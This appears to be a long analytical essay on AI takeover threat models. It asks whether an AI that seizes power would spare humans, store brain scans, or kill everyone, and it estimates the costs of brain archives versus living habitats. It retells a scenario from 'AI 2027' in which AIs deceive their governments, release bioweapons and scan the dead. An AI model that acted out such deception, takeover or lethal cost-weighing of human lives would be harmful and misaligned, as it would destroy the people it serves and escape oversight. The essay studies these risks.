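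Another of Soares's objections is more directly about survival. He wrote to Christiano that he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise prefer something similar to them, and use a billionth of its resources on that instead of on keeping people alive.

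Christiano answered that people who want to help others usually ask them first, and try something else if they object. His main argument is based on humans, the only intelligent species we can study. He thinks they would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to protect the preferences of weaker creatures, so it would be surprising to be confident that AIs will give less than a trillionth. Such slight kindness takes so few resources that neither evolution nor training puts much pressure on a mind to lose it. And if a mind's preferences are a jumble of separate parts, there are many chances for one of them to include some concern for others.

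Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to accidents such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their limited ability to track who was related to whom. Christiano thought that a long list of these accidents made kindness look more common, since other minds would have accidents of their own. AIs learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and their developers reward them for at least appearing kind. The opposing argument he took most seriously was that evolution shaped humans before they were very clever, while developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Long enough training could remove an AI's kindness, but only if kindness was a handicap in training.

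Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an AI to have a jumble of wants. Yudkowsky expects at least one to be open-ended, and Christiano expects them to include some concern for people. Both could be right about the same AI, which would then want all the sunlight and still be willing to give up a little. Yudkowsky's inference is safer, because more energy helps with almost any open-ended want, whereas few wants require keeping eight billion particular people alive. Learning from humans doesn't settle whether an AI would care about people. One contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* observed that human values range from Buddha's to Stalin's, and that a model trained to imitate anyone could act like either.

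Soares had guessed that most forms of slight care for humans in an AI would still end with people dead, though he wasn't sure he would put his confidence above 90 percent. After the exchange, he gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep existing people alive but warp them to suit itself. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, is firmer and calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

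Horses are a real example of slight care for a species that is no longer economically useful. Soares notes that their numbers fell dramatically once people had cars, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like having them around. That affection has kept the species alive, but with a much smaller population.

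## The view that records would be kept and bodies would not

An AI that has some use for people might not need them alive. If it wants to study humans, or thinks that somebody may one day pay for them, the information in their brains and genes might be all it needs. It could record that information and let everyone die without losing anything it cared about. People who expect this outcome and people who doubt it agree that a record takes fewer resources to keep than a body, but they disagree about whether the difference is large enough to affect what the AI does.

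### Scanning the dead

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, American and Chinese AIs pretend to settle their countries' arms race. They design a joint successor, Consensus-1, that inherits their aims. By early 2030 its robots have filled the industrial zones that governments gave them and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until it finds humans "too much of an impediment". It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival".

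In the scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors, datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth by 2035. A memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants, with brain scans "when appropriate", and nothing else survives from before. The only reasons they give for the scans are study or revival, and they don't say who would want to revive anybody. They add in a note: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The note is about whether a scanned person survives, not about cost.

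The story's other notes imply that keeping people alive would have taken very little of the AI's time or resources. Earlier in the story, the AI delays its takeover to be surer of winning, because expanding into space a few years later would lose it only "a tiny sliver" of what it could reach. It could also have preserved the Earth by mining Mercury and the asteroids instead. An AI that can wait years could presumably wait a month to build shelters. People die because the AI cares about their preferences roughly as much as most humans care about those of insects. The authors are unsure even of that, and find it quite plausible that such an AI would care to some extent.

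The ending describes an AI that cares a little about keeping the information and not at all about keeping the people. It doesn't argue that keeping people alive would take too many resources. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt observes that the AI already had power by that point, and that killing everyone did almost nothing to strengthen its hold.

The AI in the story does keep some bodies. It breeds human-like creatures, which are to people what corgis are to wolves, and they sit in offices all day approving of everything they see on their screens. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested more generally that an AI that wants humans around might settle for an imitation that takes fewer resources, as someone who wants a pet might settle for a plush toy. If the imitation is good enough for the AI's purposes, the AI doesn't need the original people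 in any form and may not keep records of them either.

### Selling copies to aliens

An AI would have more reason to revive people if somebody else wanted them. Soares, who posts as So8res, granted in a reply to Greenblatt that an AI might make backups of people and sell them to aliens. He called the idea "exotic" and "death-flavored", and didn't think it was worth mentioning every time he warns people about the basic danger. He doubted it was more than 50 percent likely, since it is a rather specific outcome, and he expected most versions to involve a step that most people would call death. The buyer might receive several copies of the same person, alter a copy's mind before running it, or wait billions of years before running one in a zoo.

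Selling the records is worthwhile for the AI if the price, multiplied by the chance of ever finding a buyer, exceeds what it loses by scanning people and storing the results. Finding a buyer could take a very long time. *AI 2027* mentions theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within about fifty million light years of the galaxy's edge. If that is right and the AI does all the travelling, it can't deliver anything for at least fifty million years.

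This seems to favour records overwhelmingly. A record only has to sit in a safe place, whereas a living population would have to go on for about two million generations. But the food energy comes to surprisingly little. With eight billion bodies at 100 watts each:

8 × 10¹¹ watts × 50,000,000 years × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds a year ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ joules

The Sun gives off that much energy in 3.3 seconds. If habitats used a hundred times the energy in their residents' food, the total would still be less than six minutes of sunlight. A long wait therefore matters a good deal to an AI with a few power stations and hardly at all to one with a Dyson swarm. (The calculation leaves out spare parts, repairs and the risk that something kills the residents along the way, all of which are much easier to manage for an inert archive.)

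### Keeping the choice open

The more general argument for records is that they have option value, the benefit of being able to decide later. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that the AI has to choose what to do with people early on, before it has built its largest computers and before it knows what aliens exist, what they would offer in trade, or whether it makes sense to trade with beings it can never meet.

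The commenter imagined that some buyers might pay extra for a humanity that had remained intact and had its own star system. Others might care about humans but prefer a pristine copy to the descendants of people who had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Others might just be curious. A record could satisfy nearly all of them, because the AI could use it to rebuild the bodies later, and even the solar system. The AI would lose only the buyers who insist on the unmodified original, which the commenter thought was a very odd thing to care about that strongly.

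More buyers also means a better price. Suppose altruists would pay up to 100 for humanity and curious zookeepers up to 60. If the AI has only living people to offer, and the zookeepers want copies, the altruists have no competition and need to offer only slightly more than the AI's expenses. If it has records that both groups want, the altruists must offer more than 60.

In a separate forum discussion, one participant doubted that a vast AI would lose much if it wiped out humanity but kept "a few yotta bytes of data in cold storage". A yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes, so this is a few hundred terabytes per person. The data would encode genomes and the wiring of brains, and the AI could use it to recreate people if it needed them. The participant compared this to wiping out bacteria, which would be no loss to someone who could reinvent anything useful the bacteria might have provided.

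Another participant replied that scanning brains would take a lot of a young AI's resources. It might have to keep people alive until it had more, and by then their atoms would matter less to it. As a compromise, this participant suggested, the AI could build a space station with an apartment for everyone, using about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, or a billionth of the Earth. The first participant answered that the AI could freeze the brains or preserve them in plastic long before it could scan them all, and that this would take far fewer resources than building apartments in space. This is a good answer to the objection about resources, since a preserved brain is itself a kind of record and the AI could put off scanning it indefinitely.

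Option value can also be a reason to keep people alive. In an open letter asking future AIs to spare life on Earth, Chakrabarti (2025) starts from the same uncertainty and argues that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to know far more later, and may then discover a reason to want biological life. Chakrabarti concludes that the AI should leave humanity and its ecosystem alone in the meantime.

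The AI could also do both by letting people live out their lives and recording each brain at death. It would then have an archive and an unbroken population to offer. It would lack only records of people as they were at the moment of takeover, because a detailed scan currently destroys the brain. Keeping both preserves the most options, so the argument for keeping only records depends on living people requiring significant extra resources.

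### How much more a living population would cost

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would cost between zero and three orders of magnitude more than making uploads. At the low end, it costs no more than uploading. The range applies once AIs have secured their power, and it depends on his view that most of the cost of either option is the initial delay.

That view is easier to assess with the costs written separately. Suppose that housing people delays the AI and so loses it resources worth D₁, and that they use up L from then on. Scanning them delays it at a loss of D₂, and keeping the results uses up S. Then

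cost of bodies ÷ cost of records = (D₁ + L) ÷ (D₂ + S)

The gap could be small even though L is certainly far larger than S. If L and S are both tiny compared with the losses from delay, the ratio is close to D₁ ÷ D₂, and D₁ and D₂ could be similar. The commenter who found the gap implausibly small was thinking of L and S.

The figures for sunlight support Greenblatt on this point. An AI that finishes its Dyson swarm a month late loses about 2.6 million seconds of the Sun's output. Feeding eight billion people for fifty million years takes 3.3 seconds of that output, which is 800,000 times less. Even with the hundredfold allowance for habitats, the month's delay loses 8,000 times as much sunlight as keeping people alive would use, before counting any galaxies the AI fails to reach.

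The commenter came to accept this. They agreed that the main question was how much the AI would slow down at the start and how much it would value what it lost by doing so. They thought leaving people one star for the long term would matter little, provided people couldn't interfere with the AI's other plans, and preventing that didn't seem hard. They still thought the delay itself would lose the AI many galaxies.

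That leaves the ratio of the two delays. Greenblatt offers only a judgement that they "seem comparable". If housing everyone delayed the AI by a month, a thousandfold gap would mean that scanning delayed it by only 44 minutes. This could happen if the AI did nearly all the scanning alongside its other work.

Whether it keeps people alive or stores records of them, the AI has to reach billions of people. In *AI 2027*, factories turn out a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and the robot economy doubles in about a year or less. If robot production doubled once a year, there would be roughly 50 million robots by mid-2030, one for every 160 or so people. Robots preserving brains would have to work quickly, because brain tissue starts to decay soon after death, but a robot with a supply of preservative could preserve a brain on the spot. Living people can walk to a collection point and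 eat from existing stocks while they wait, but they need finished shelters when they arrive. Preserving brains without scanning them is probably the quickest option, and the gap between that and building shelters might well exceed Greenblatt's factor of a thousand.

How much the gap matters depends on how much the AI is willing to give up. If uploads take a trillionth of its resources, as Greenblatt guesses, and shelters take a thousand times as much, an AI willing to give up a hundred-billionth would make uploads and let the bodies die. An AI willing to give up a millionth could provide both uploads and shelters, and one willing to give up only a quadrillionth could provide neither.

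Suppose, for illustration, that the share of its resources an AI would use to preserve people is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 orders of magnitude between a quadrillionth and all of them. If keeping people alive takes a thousand times the resources of storing records of them, the AI would keep the records but not the people in a fifth of cases. If it takes ten times the resources, that falls to a fifteenth. These low fractions fit one forum writer's view that any preference strong enough to save people's brain states should also be strong enough to keep them alive. The result is less reassuring if most AIs that care about people care only barely, because their willingness would then cluster near the bottom of the range, where the gap between the two options lies.

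### Whether a buyer would want people's wishes respected

A small difference in cost would not protect anyone if the AI or its customers preferred records. Greenblatt thinks they mostly wouldn't. He expects that much of the motivation for keeping humans would be to give them what they want, and many people regard being scanned against their will as death. Somebody who cares about people for their own sake will pay slightly more to keep them alive. He would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans about as bad as killing them.

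He also thinks somebody is likely to offer something in exchange for human survival, so the AI would not be keeping people merely on the chance of a trade. Before its industry kills anyone, an AI might be clever enough to make deals with parties it can never meet. He says the AIs in the story by Kokotajlo and his co-authors could probably have done this well before they killed people. Trade matters to his estimate because he attributes to it about 60 percent of the plausibility of an AI caring slightly about people, and the other 40 percent to the AI's own values.

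The commenter thought Greenblatt was expecting a remarkable coincidence, because aliens could want so many different things that their wishes are unlikely to match those of people now living. Aliens might feel about human choices as people feel about the choices of trees, and even a benevolent being might not work out what a tree would object to. The commenter accepted that very different minds might converge on respecting others' boundaries, but thought this value could be applied in many ways. They thought even a 10 percent chance that trade leads to people straightforwardly surviving was too high.

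The commenter also suggested that some people, if they understood their situation, might prefer storage or a comfortable simulation to life in a bare shelter. An AI could decide that it knew what people would want if they thought about it for a month, and upload them without asking. Or it could offer them a choice between staying in their bodies and being uploaded with a standard of living a thousand times higher. The commenter expected most people to choose uploading on reflection, but called their consent ambiguous at best, since the AI would have arranged the choice. Greenblatt replied that a rule against uploading people who consider it death, unless there is no better option, seems natural and would take few extra resources.

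People would not all answer alike. Another reader of the notes suspected that many, especially those who hope their souls will live on, would be more frightened by an alien zoo than by an ordinary death. An AI that respected individual wishes would have to house those who refused to be scanned and could scan the rest. This could take less time and fewer resources than housing everyone. If only a tenth of people refused, the AI would need a tenth as many shelters, and gathering those people might delay it less.

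Greenblatt's argument is persuasive if the customer cares about people, but a customer who is only curious about them has no reason to reward the AI for keeping them comfortable, or even conscious. His argument also works only if the customer can tell the AI what it wants in time. If the AI has to guess, keeping records is safer, because it can still turn a record into a living person but can't undo a million years of history that the customer didn't want.

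### Restoring a biosphere or sparing it

Holding records as stock assumes that restoring what they describe would not cost too much. Chakrabarti doubts this for the Earth as a whole, conceding in the letter that an AI could destroy the biosphere and bring it back later, but warning that this would probably be costly. Sparing the biosphere also has an opportunity cost, but that might be lower than the cost of destroying and restoring it. Chakrabarti asks an AI that is determined to go ahead to at least make sure it has the technical ability to put everything back.

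Chakrabarti gives no figures, and the comparison leaves out the chance that the AI never wants the biosphere back. Let P be the cost of sparing it, R the cost of restoring it and q the probability that the AI will ever choose to restore it. Destroying it is then the cheaper plan on average if

q × R < P

If restoring the biosphere costs ten times as much as sparing it, an AI that sees a 5 percent chance of wanting it back would still expect destroying it to cost half as much as sparing it. Chakrabarti's argument is much stronger for an AI that already intends to bring people back, because q, the probability that it will want the biosphere back, is then close to 1.

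Timing makes restoration look even less demanding. An AI would have to preserve the biosphere while its resources were smallest, but could restore it after they had grown. If its industry doubled every year, the share needed for a project of a fixed size would fall to about a thousandth of its starting level in ten years. An AI that only wanted people back could also revive them in habitats without restoring the biosphere.

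But a restored biosphere would be worth less to some buyers and might not be a faithful copy. The genomes of every animal and plant would not be enough to rebuild the biosphere, because they leave out soils, soil and gut microbes, and whatever young animals learn from their parents. The AI would have to record all of this before it began. Chakrabarti adds that revived humans would trust the AI much less than humans it had spared. An AI with complete power over them may not care about their distrust, but it might care what aliens think.

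The letter suggests that aliens might be able to tell whether the humans they meet are survivors or replacements, because people have been sending radio signals into space for decades. Those signals travel at the speed of light, so they will arrive before any probe the AI sends. They may be far too faint to detect after crossing fifty million light years, but an AI that hoped to pass off a restored humanity as the original would have to rely on that.

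## How much information a brain record holds and what storing it takes

The size of a brain record depends on what it has to keep. Estimates for one human brain range from about 125 megabytes, for everything a person remembers, to 310 yottabytes, for the position and velocity of every molecule. (A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, a zettabyte 10²¹ and a yottabyte 10²⁴.) The records that neuroscientists might one day make lie between about a petabyte and a few zettabytes, which differ by a factor of more than a million. An archive of everyone alive would fit in a cargo plane at the low end of that range and would outweigh the brains it describes at the high end.

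### Images of the tissue

A record of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about half the size of a grain of rice, fills 1.4 petabytes, according to *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024). The sample contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Surgeons removed it from the temporal lobe of a person with epilepsy to reach the source of the seizures underneath. A team at Harvard then cut it into more than 5,000 slices, each about 30 nanometres thick, and spent 326 days photographing them, according to *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024).

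A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 1.2 million times as large as the sample. Images of all of it would therefore take

1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes

or 1.7 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues get 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by dividing a brain into cubes 10 nanometres wide and allowing two bytes for each. Cubes 25 nanometres wide would bring this down to between 128 and 180 exabytes, but researchers usually want 10 to 20 nanometres to make out synapses properly, and the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. All the digital storage in the world came to around 16 zettabytes in 2025. That would hold fewer than ten brains.

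Images compress well, though. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that shrinks them 128-fold without harming the later tracing of neurons. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics*, compress them further with a neural network that uses one byte to encode each patch of an image as one of 256 learned patterns. At the highest compression setting, each patch is 32 by 32 pixels, so the image shrinks 1,024-fold.

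They then tested whether other software could still use the compressed images. A synapse detector scored 94.1 percent with the originals and 93.9 percent with images compressed 512-fold. Images of a whole brain compressed that much would take up about 3.3 exabytes.

This is good evidence that the images hold far more than a program needs to find synapses, but it doesn't mean the compressed images can replace the originals. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of compressed images of human brain tissue to their originals fell from 0.98 at 16-fold compression to 0.46 at 1,024-fold. The network also sometimes filled in faint or broken membranes. That helps someone tracing a neuron, but it could give a record of a particular person plausible details that were never in the brain. Yang and colleagues suggest storing chosen structures, such as mitochondria, at high resolution alongside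 the compressed images, which requires knowing in advance which structures matter.

### Wiring diagrams and the strength of synapses

A wiring diagram leaves out the images and lists which neurons connect to which. Complete diagrams exist only for small animals. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents one of the most recent, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

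Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, worked out how many bytes a human diagram would need for each synapse:

- 10 bytes to identify the two neurons, at 5 bytes each. (Four bytes could distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion.)
- 4 bytes to identify the two points of contact, since a neuron has thousands of them.
- 24 bytes for the positions of those points, with three coordinates each.
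- 8 bytes for their sizes.

The first two items are enough to show what connects to what, and they add up to 14 bytes. All four add up to 46. Nowinski multiplies this by half the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, because every synapse belongs to two neurons. With 86 billion neurons and 10,000 synapses on each, the basic diagram takes

½ × 86 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ × 14 bytes ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or 6 petabytes, and the full version takes 20. His whole range runs from 0.14 to 95 petabytes, mainly because published counts of synapses per neuron differ by a factor of 30.

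The imaged tissue samples narrow that down. If the whole brain had as many synapses per cubic millimetre as the human sample, it would have 180 trillion, and a diagram would take between 2.5 and 8.3 petabytes. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, where synapses are denser, and found about 520 million (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). At that density a human brain would have about 630 trillion synapses, and the basic diagram would take 9 petabytes. Neither density holds throughout the brain, but 1 to 10 petabytes looks like a fair estimate for a compact diagram.

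The diagram also has to include how strong each synapse is. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured how finely the brain sets synaptic strength, using size as a proxy because stronger synapses are larger. In a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, they looked for places where one nerve fibre connected twice to the same branch of a neuron. The two synapses have had the same history of signals, so their sizes would differ if the brain adjusted strengths imprecisely.

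The two synapses in each pair were nearly identical in size, with a typical variation of 8.3 percent, although the largest synapses in the block had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 26 sizes would fit into that range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time. Since log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7, a synapse can store about 4.7 bits. They had only 17 pairs, from three animals.

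Later estimates are mostly a little lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) distinguished 24 sizes and estimated 4.1 to 4.59 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* gives 4.1 bits for the part of the hippocampus that Bartol and colleagues studied, but 2 bits for another part, the dentate gyrus, where synapses had only five distinguishable sizes. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals.

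This disagreement hardly affects the size of a record. One byte can distinguish 256 strengths, far more than anyone has found, and a byte for each of 430 trillion synapses adds 0.43 petabytes to a 6-petabyte diagram that is mostly addresses. Synapses may also store information jointly, as the theoretical work in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* suggests. If so, adding up the bits in separate synapses is the wrong way to calculate a brain's memory, but the size of the record hardly changes, because a record of every strength also captures the combinations.

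A more serious problem is that a diagram preserves the mistakes made in tracing it. Software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together. In the original release of the human sample, people had checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons, spending more than three and a half hours on each. Correcting the remaining mistakes later, for example by tracing the neurons again with better software, requires the original images.

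### Adding the molecules

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little about which receptors and ion channels they contain, and these affect how a neuron responds to a signal. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve its parts, can now show about 20 proteins. The storage this extra detail needs depends on whether the record keeps the raw images or only the amounts of each protein. Imaging a brain in 30 colours would multiply the raw data by 30, to about 72 zettabytes by the method of Zanichelli and colleagues. Storing one byte for the amount of each of 20 proteins at each of 430 trillion synapses would add only 8.6 petabytes.

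Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out these choices as a ladder in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published. Each rung adds something to the one before:

| What the record describes | Size for one brain |
|---|---|
| Neurons, connections and the state of each synapse | 8 petabytes |
| Electrical state of each small section of a neuron | 10 petabytes |
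| Concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each section | 1 exabyte |
| Concentrations of about 1,000 proteins and other molecules | 10 exabytes |
| States of the protein complexes | 100 exabytes |
| Where in each section the molecules are | 1 zettabyte |
| Type, position, velocity and state of every molecule | 310 yottabytes |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the first two agree well with Nowinski's. In an informal poll in 2008, at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought an emulation would need between the first and third levels of detail, which take 8 petabytes and 1 exabyte to store. Two thought a simpler model might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might need the states or even the locations of protein complexes, although later ones would probably need less detail. How much detail an emulation needs is still an open question.

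### What a person remembers

Estimates based on what people can remember are far smaller. The psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that people learn about two bits a second while awake. That adds up to 1.5 billion bits over a lifetime, or about a billion after forgetting. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, so the memories of eight billion people would fit into one exabyte.

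The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap lists Landauer's figure beside others that are wildly larger. One, by John von Neumann, is 10²⁰ bits, or 12.5 exabytes, for storing every nerve impulse of a lifetime. Another is 10⁸⁴³² bits, more than physics allows in an object the size of a brain. (The roadmap also contains what looks like a slip. It gives 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits for a detailed electrical model, but its inputs multiply to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes, in line with the ladder.)

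Landauer's estimate of 125 megabytes is probably the least useful for planning an archive. It covers the information a person takes in, which nobody knows how to separate from the tissue that holds it. It also leaves out whatever determines how the person reacts to a memory. That much data might be enough for an AI that wanted life stories, but it could get most of those by asking people.

### The weight of an archive of humanity

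Storing eight billion brain diagrams of 1 to 10 petabytes each would take 8 to 80 yottabytes, or 500 to 5,000 times the world's digital storage in 2025. The weight of these records would depend on the storage medium.

DNA is one of the densest media that anyone has made to work. It stores data as a sequence of four chemical letters, so each letter can hold two bits. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski wrote 2.1 megabytes into synthetic DNA and recovered every byte from a sample of about ten trillionths of a gram. That is a density of 215 petabytes per gram:

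2.15 × 10⁶ bytes ÷ 10⁻¹¹ grams ≈ 2.15 × 10¹⁷ bytes per gram

The theoretical limit is about 2,000 times higher than Erlich and Zielinski's density of 215 petabytes per gram. A gram of single-stranded DNA contains about 1.8 × 10²¹ letters, enough for 460 exabytes, but their sample contained over a thousand copies of each strand. The 215-petabyte figure already includes those copies, and a better method of reading DNA could work with fewer.

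At that density, the diagrams of everyone alive would weigh between 37 and 370 tonnes. The raw images would weigh 63 million tonnes.

That test stored only two megabytes, though. Erlich and Zielinski paid about $7,000 to have the DNA made, and at that price per megabyte, a petabyte would cost more than $3 trillion. An AI that had taken over would presumably find cheaper ways to make DNA. Living cells copy DNA using very little energy, but copying an existing sequence is much easier than writing a new one, and the AI would have to write a different sequence for each person.

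Glass is easier to keep but much heavier. In 2026, Microsoft's Project Silica team reported using lasers to write 4.8 terabytes into a square of glass 12 centimetres across and 2 millimetres thick. The square weighs about 64 grams, so it holds about 75 gigabytes per gram. At that density, a person's wiring diagram would take between 13 and 130 kilograms of glass.

| Record of each person | Size for one person | Eight billion people, in DNA | Eight billion people, in glass |
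|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's estimate of memories | 125 megabytes | 5 grams | 13 tonnes |
| Wiring diagram | 1–10 petabytes | 37–370 tonnes | 110 million–1.1 billion tonnes |
| Images compressed 512-fold | 3.3 exabytes | 120,000 tonnes | 350 billion tonnes |
| Raw images | 1.7 zettabytes | 63 million tonnes | 180 trillion tonnes |
| Every molecule | 310 yottabytes | 12 trillion tonnes | 3 × 10¹⁹ tonnes |

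The last row shows how much the level of detail can affect an archive's weight. In DNA, an archive of every molecule in every human brain would weigh slightly more than Phobos, the larger moon of Mars. In glass, it would weigh almost half as much as our own Moon. An AI with a whole solar system to use could still spare the material for the DNA archive, but the amount needed for the glass one would not be negligible. The choice of medium matters much less for wiring diagrams, because even a billion tonnes is only about the weight of an asteroid a kilometre wide.

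### Keeping the brains themselves

The AI could also leave the information where it is. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so eight billion of them come to

8 × 10⁹ × 1.4 kg ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰ kg

or 11 million tonnes, not counting containers and fluid. Packed together, they would fill a cube about 213 metres on each side. That is 30,000 times the weight of the larger set of diagrams in DNA, but less than a fifth of the weight of the raw images. A record of every molecule in one brain would take about 1,400 tonnes of DNA, a million times the weight of the brain. For fine detail, the brain is by far the most compact record of itself.

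The AI could preserve brain tissue and scan it later, so it would not have to decide right away how detailed the scan should be. A chemical fixative such as glutaraldehyde locks proteins in place within minutes of reaching them.

Fixing a whole brain well takes some care, because the fixative, glutaraldehyde, has to reach every part of it through the blood vessels before decay sets in. In 2018 the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for doing this with a pig's brain. Its method adds antifreeze after the fixative and stores the brain at about −135 °C, and electron microscopes could still show the synapses afterwards. The cold matters for long storage because glutaraldehyde binds proteins well but leaves many of the fats in cell membranes free to move.

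But nobody can copy a preserved brain without cutting it up. If a piece crumbles or a container leaks, there is no copy to repair it from, whereas the AI could make as many copies of a file as it liked. The AI would therefore probably do best to store brains only as a first stage, and turn them into data once it can.

### Keeping records readable

No storage medium lasts forever. Water and heat break the chains of DNA. In a 2012 study of moa bones from New Zealand, Morten Allentoft and colleagues found that DNA fragments of a certain length had a half-life of 521 years at around 13 °C. DNA lasts much longer when it is kept dry and cold. In 2015, Robert Grass and colleagues at ETH Zurich sealed DNA inside glass beads, heated it to speed up the decay, and recovered the data without error. From the decay rate, they estimated that it would last about 2,000 years in a central European climate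 and over two million years at −18 °C. The glass adds weight. If DNA made up only a hundredth of the total, the diagrams of everyone alive would weigh between 3,700 and 37,000 tonnes. Project Silica's glass squares should last more than 10,000 years at room temperature.

For longer periods, or against accidents, the AI would have to store extra data and check it from time to time. Zanichelli and colleagues allow for two to three times the storage to cover backups. How much the AI would really need depends on how long it wants the records to last. If it is waiting for a buyer fifty million light years away, that is at least 500,000 centuries. Suppose that each copy of a record has a 1 percent chance of being lost in any century, that losses are independent, and that the AI replaces lost copies at the end of each century. A record then disappears for good only if all its copies fail in the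 same century. With n copies, the chance of that over the whole period is roughly

500,000 × 0.01ⁿ

when the result is small. Three copies are not enough, because about 39 percent of people would be lost. Seven copies would lose about 40 people out of eight billion.

An error-correcting code does better with much less storage. The AI could split each record into ten pieces and calculate ten more from them, so that any ten of the twenty can rebuild the original. This only doubles the size of the archive. A person's record is lost if eleven or more pieces fail in the same century, which has a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ in any given century. Over fifty million years and eight billion people, the expected number of losses is 0.06, so most likely nobody would be lost. CDs and spacecraft use codes of this family, and Grass and colleagues used one for their DNA storage.

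This calculation assumes that the pieces fail independently, but a single collision, a flaw in one batch of glass or a mistake in the checking software could destroy many at once. The AI would want to spread the pieces over several sites, which would give it more places to guard.

Regular checks take energy, but not a great deal. A hard drive uses roughly 10 watts to read two billion bits a second, or 5 nanojoules per bit. Reading the larger archive of 80 yottabytes once a century at that rate would use

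6.4 × 10²⁶ bits × 5 × 10⁻⁹ joules ÷ 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 10⁹ watts

on average. One gigawatt is the output of a large power station, and one eight-hundredth of the 800 gigawatts that eight billion living bodies use. With the error-correcting code it would be two gigawatts. For raw images the same routine would take about 170,000 gigawatts, or over 200 times as much as the bodies. The AI could check them far less often, or leave them in the cold and hope for the best, but with that much detail a record is no longer automatically cheaper to look after than a person.

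### Finding out which details a usable record needs

All of these estimates depend on which biological details a faithful emulation requires, which Zanichelli and colleagues call a central unresolved question. The candidates they list include glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell), hormones, ion concentrations and the rules by which synapses change. If the connections between neurons and their strengths are enough, the record takes 10 petabytes, but if it also needs the states of protein complexes, it takes 10,000 times as much.

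The mouse cortex data from 2025 come closest to a test. Before the MICrONS researchers sliced up their cubic millimetre of cortex, they showed the living mouse natural videos and recorded the responses of more than 70,000 neurons in that tissue. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model trained on those responses and uses it to predict structural properties of the neurons. How a neuron behaves is therefore linked to how it looks under the microscope. A usable record would require predicting behaviour from structure instead, and for a whole brain at once.

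The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap suggests looking for the minimum level of detail by building the most detailed model possible, then removing detail step by step until the behaviour starts to change. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a smaller version of this test for synapses. Researchers would record electrical signals between neurons in a living mouse, then image the same neurons with labels for their receptors and look for the smallest set of labels that predicts the signals.

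A convincing experiment would combine these and also test for individuality. Researchers could train mice to do different things, record how their neurons respond when stimulated one at a time, and then preserve and scan the brains. A second team that hadn't seen the recordings and didn't know what each mouse had learned would build emulations from the scans alone. They would start with every detail, then try less detailed versions: without the protein labels, with fewer levels of synaptic strength, and finally with only the connections. The roadmap's standard for emulating an individual is that the result resembles the original brain more than any other brain, so each emulation would have to match the right mouse and the right training. The smallest record that still passed would give the first measured size for a mouse, and scaling it up by the number of synapses would give a rough size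 for a person.

Nobody can do this yet, because no one has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, let alone one with labelled proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can record and map much more of the same nervous system. Even a clear result in mice might miss something that matters for human language or decades-old memories. An AI that had to act before it knew the answer would have good reason to preserve whole brains, 11 million tonnes of tissue in all, because they would keep details it might later need.

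## The least that living people need, judged from sealed habitats

A living person in a habitat needs air, water and food every day, and machines that keep supplying them for a lifetime, while a preserved brain needs a container and something to keep it cold. Space agencies have measured the daily needs closely. The best evidence about the machines comes from the International Space Station and a few experiments in which people lived in sealed buildings on Earth.

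### A day's supplies

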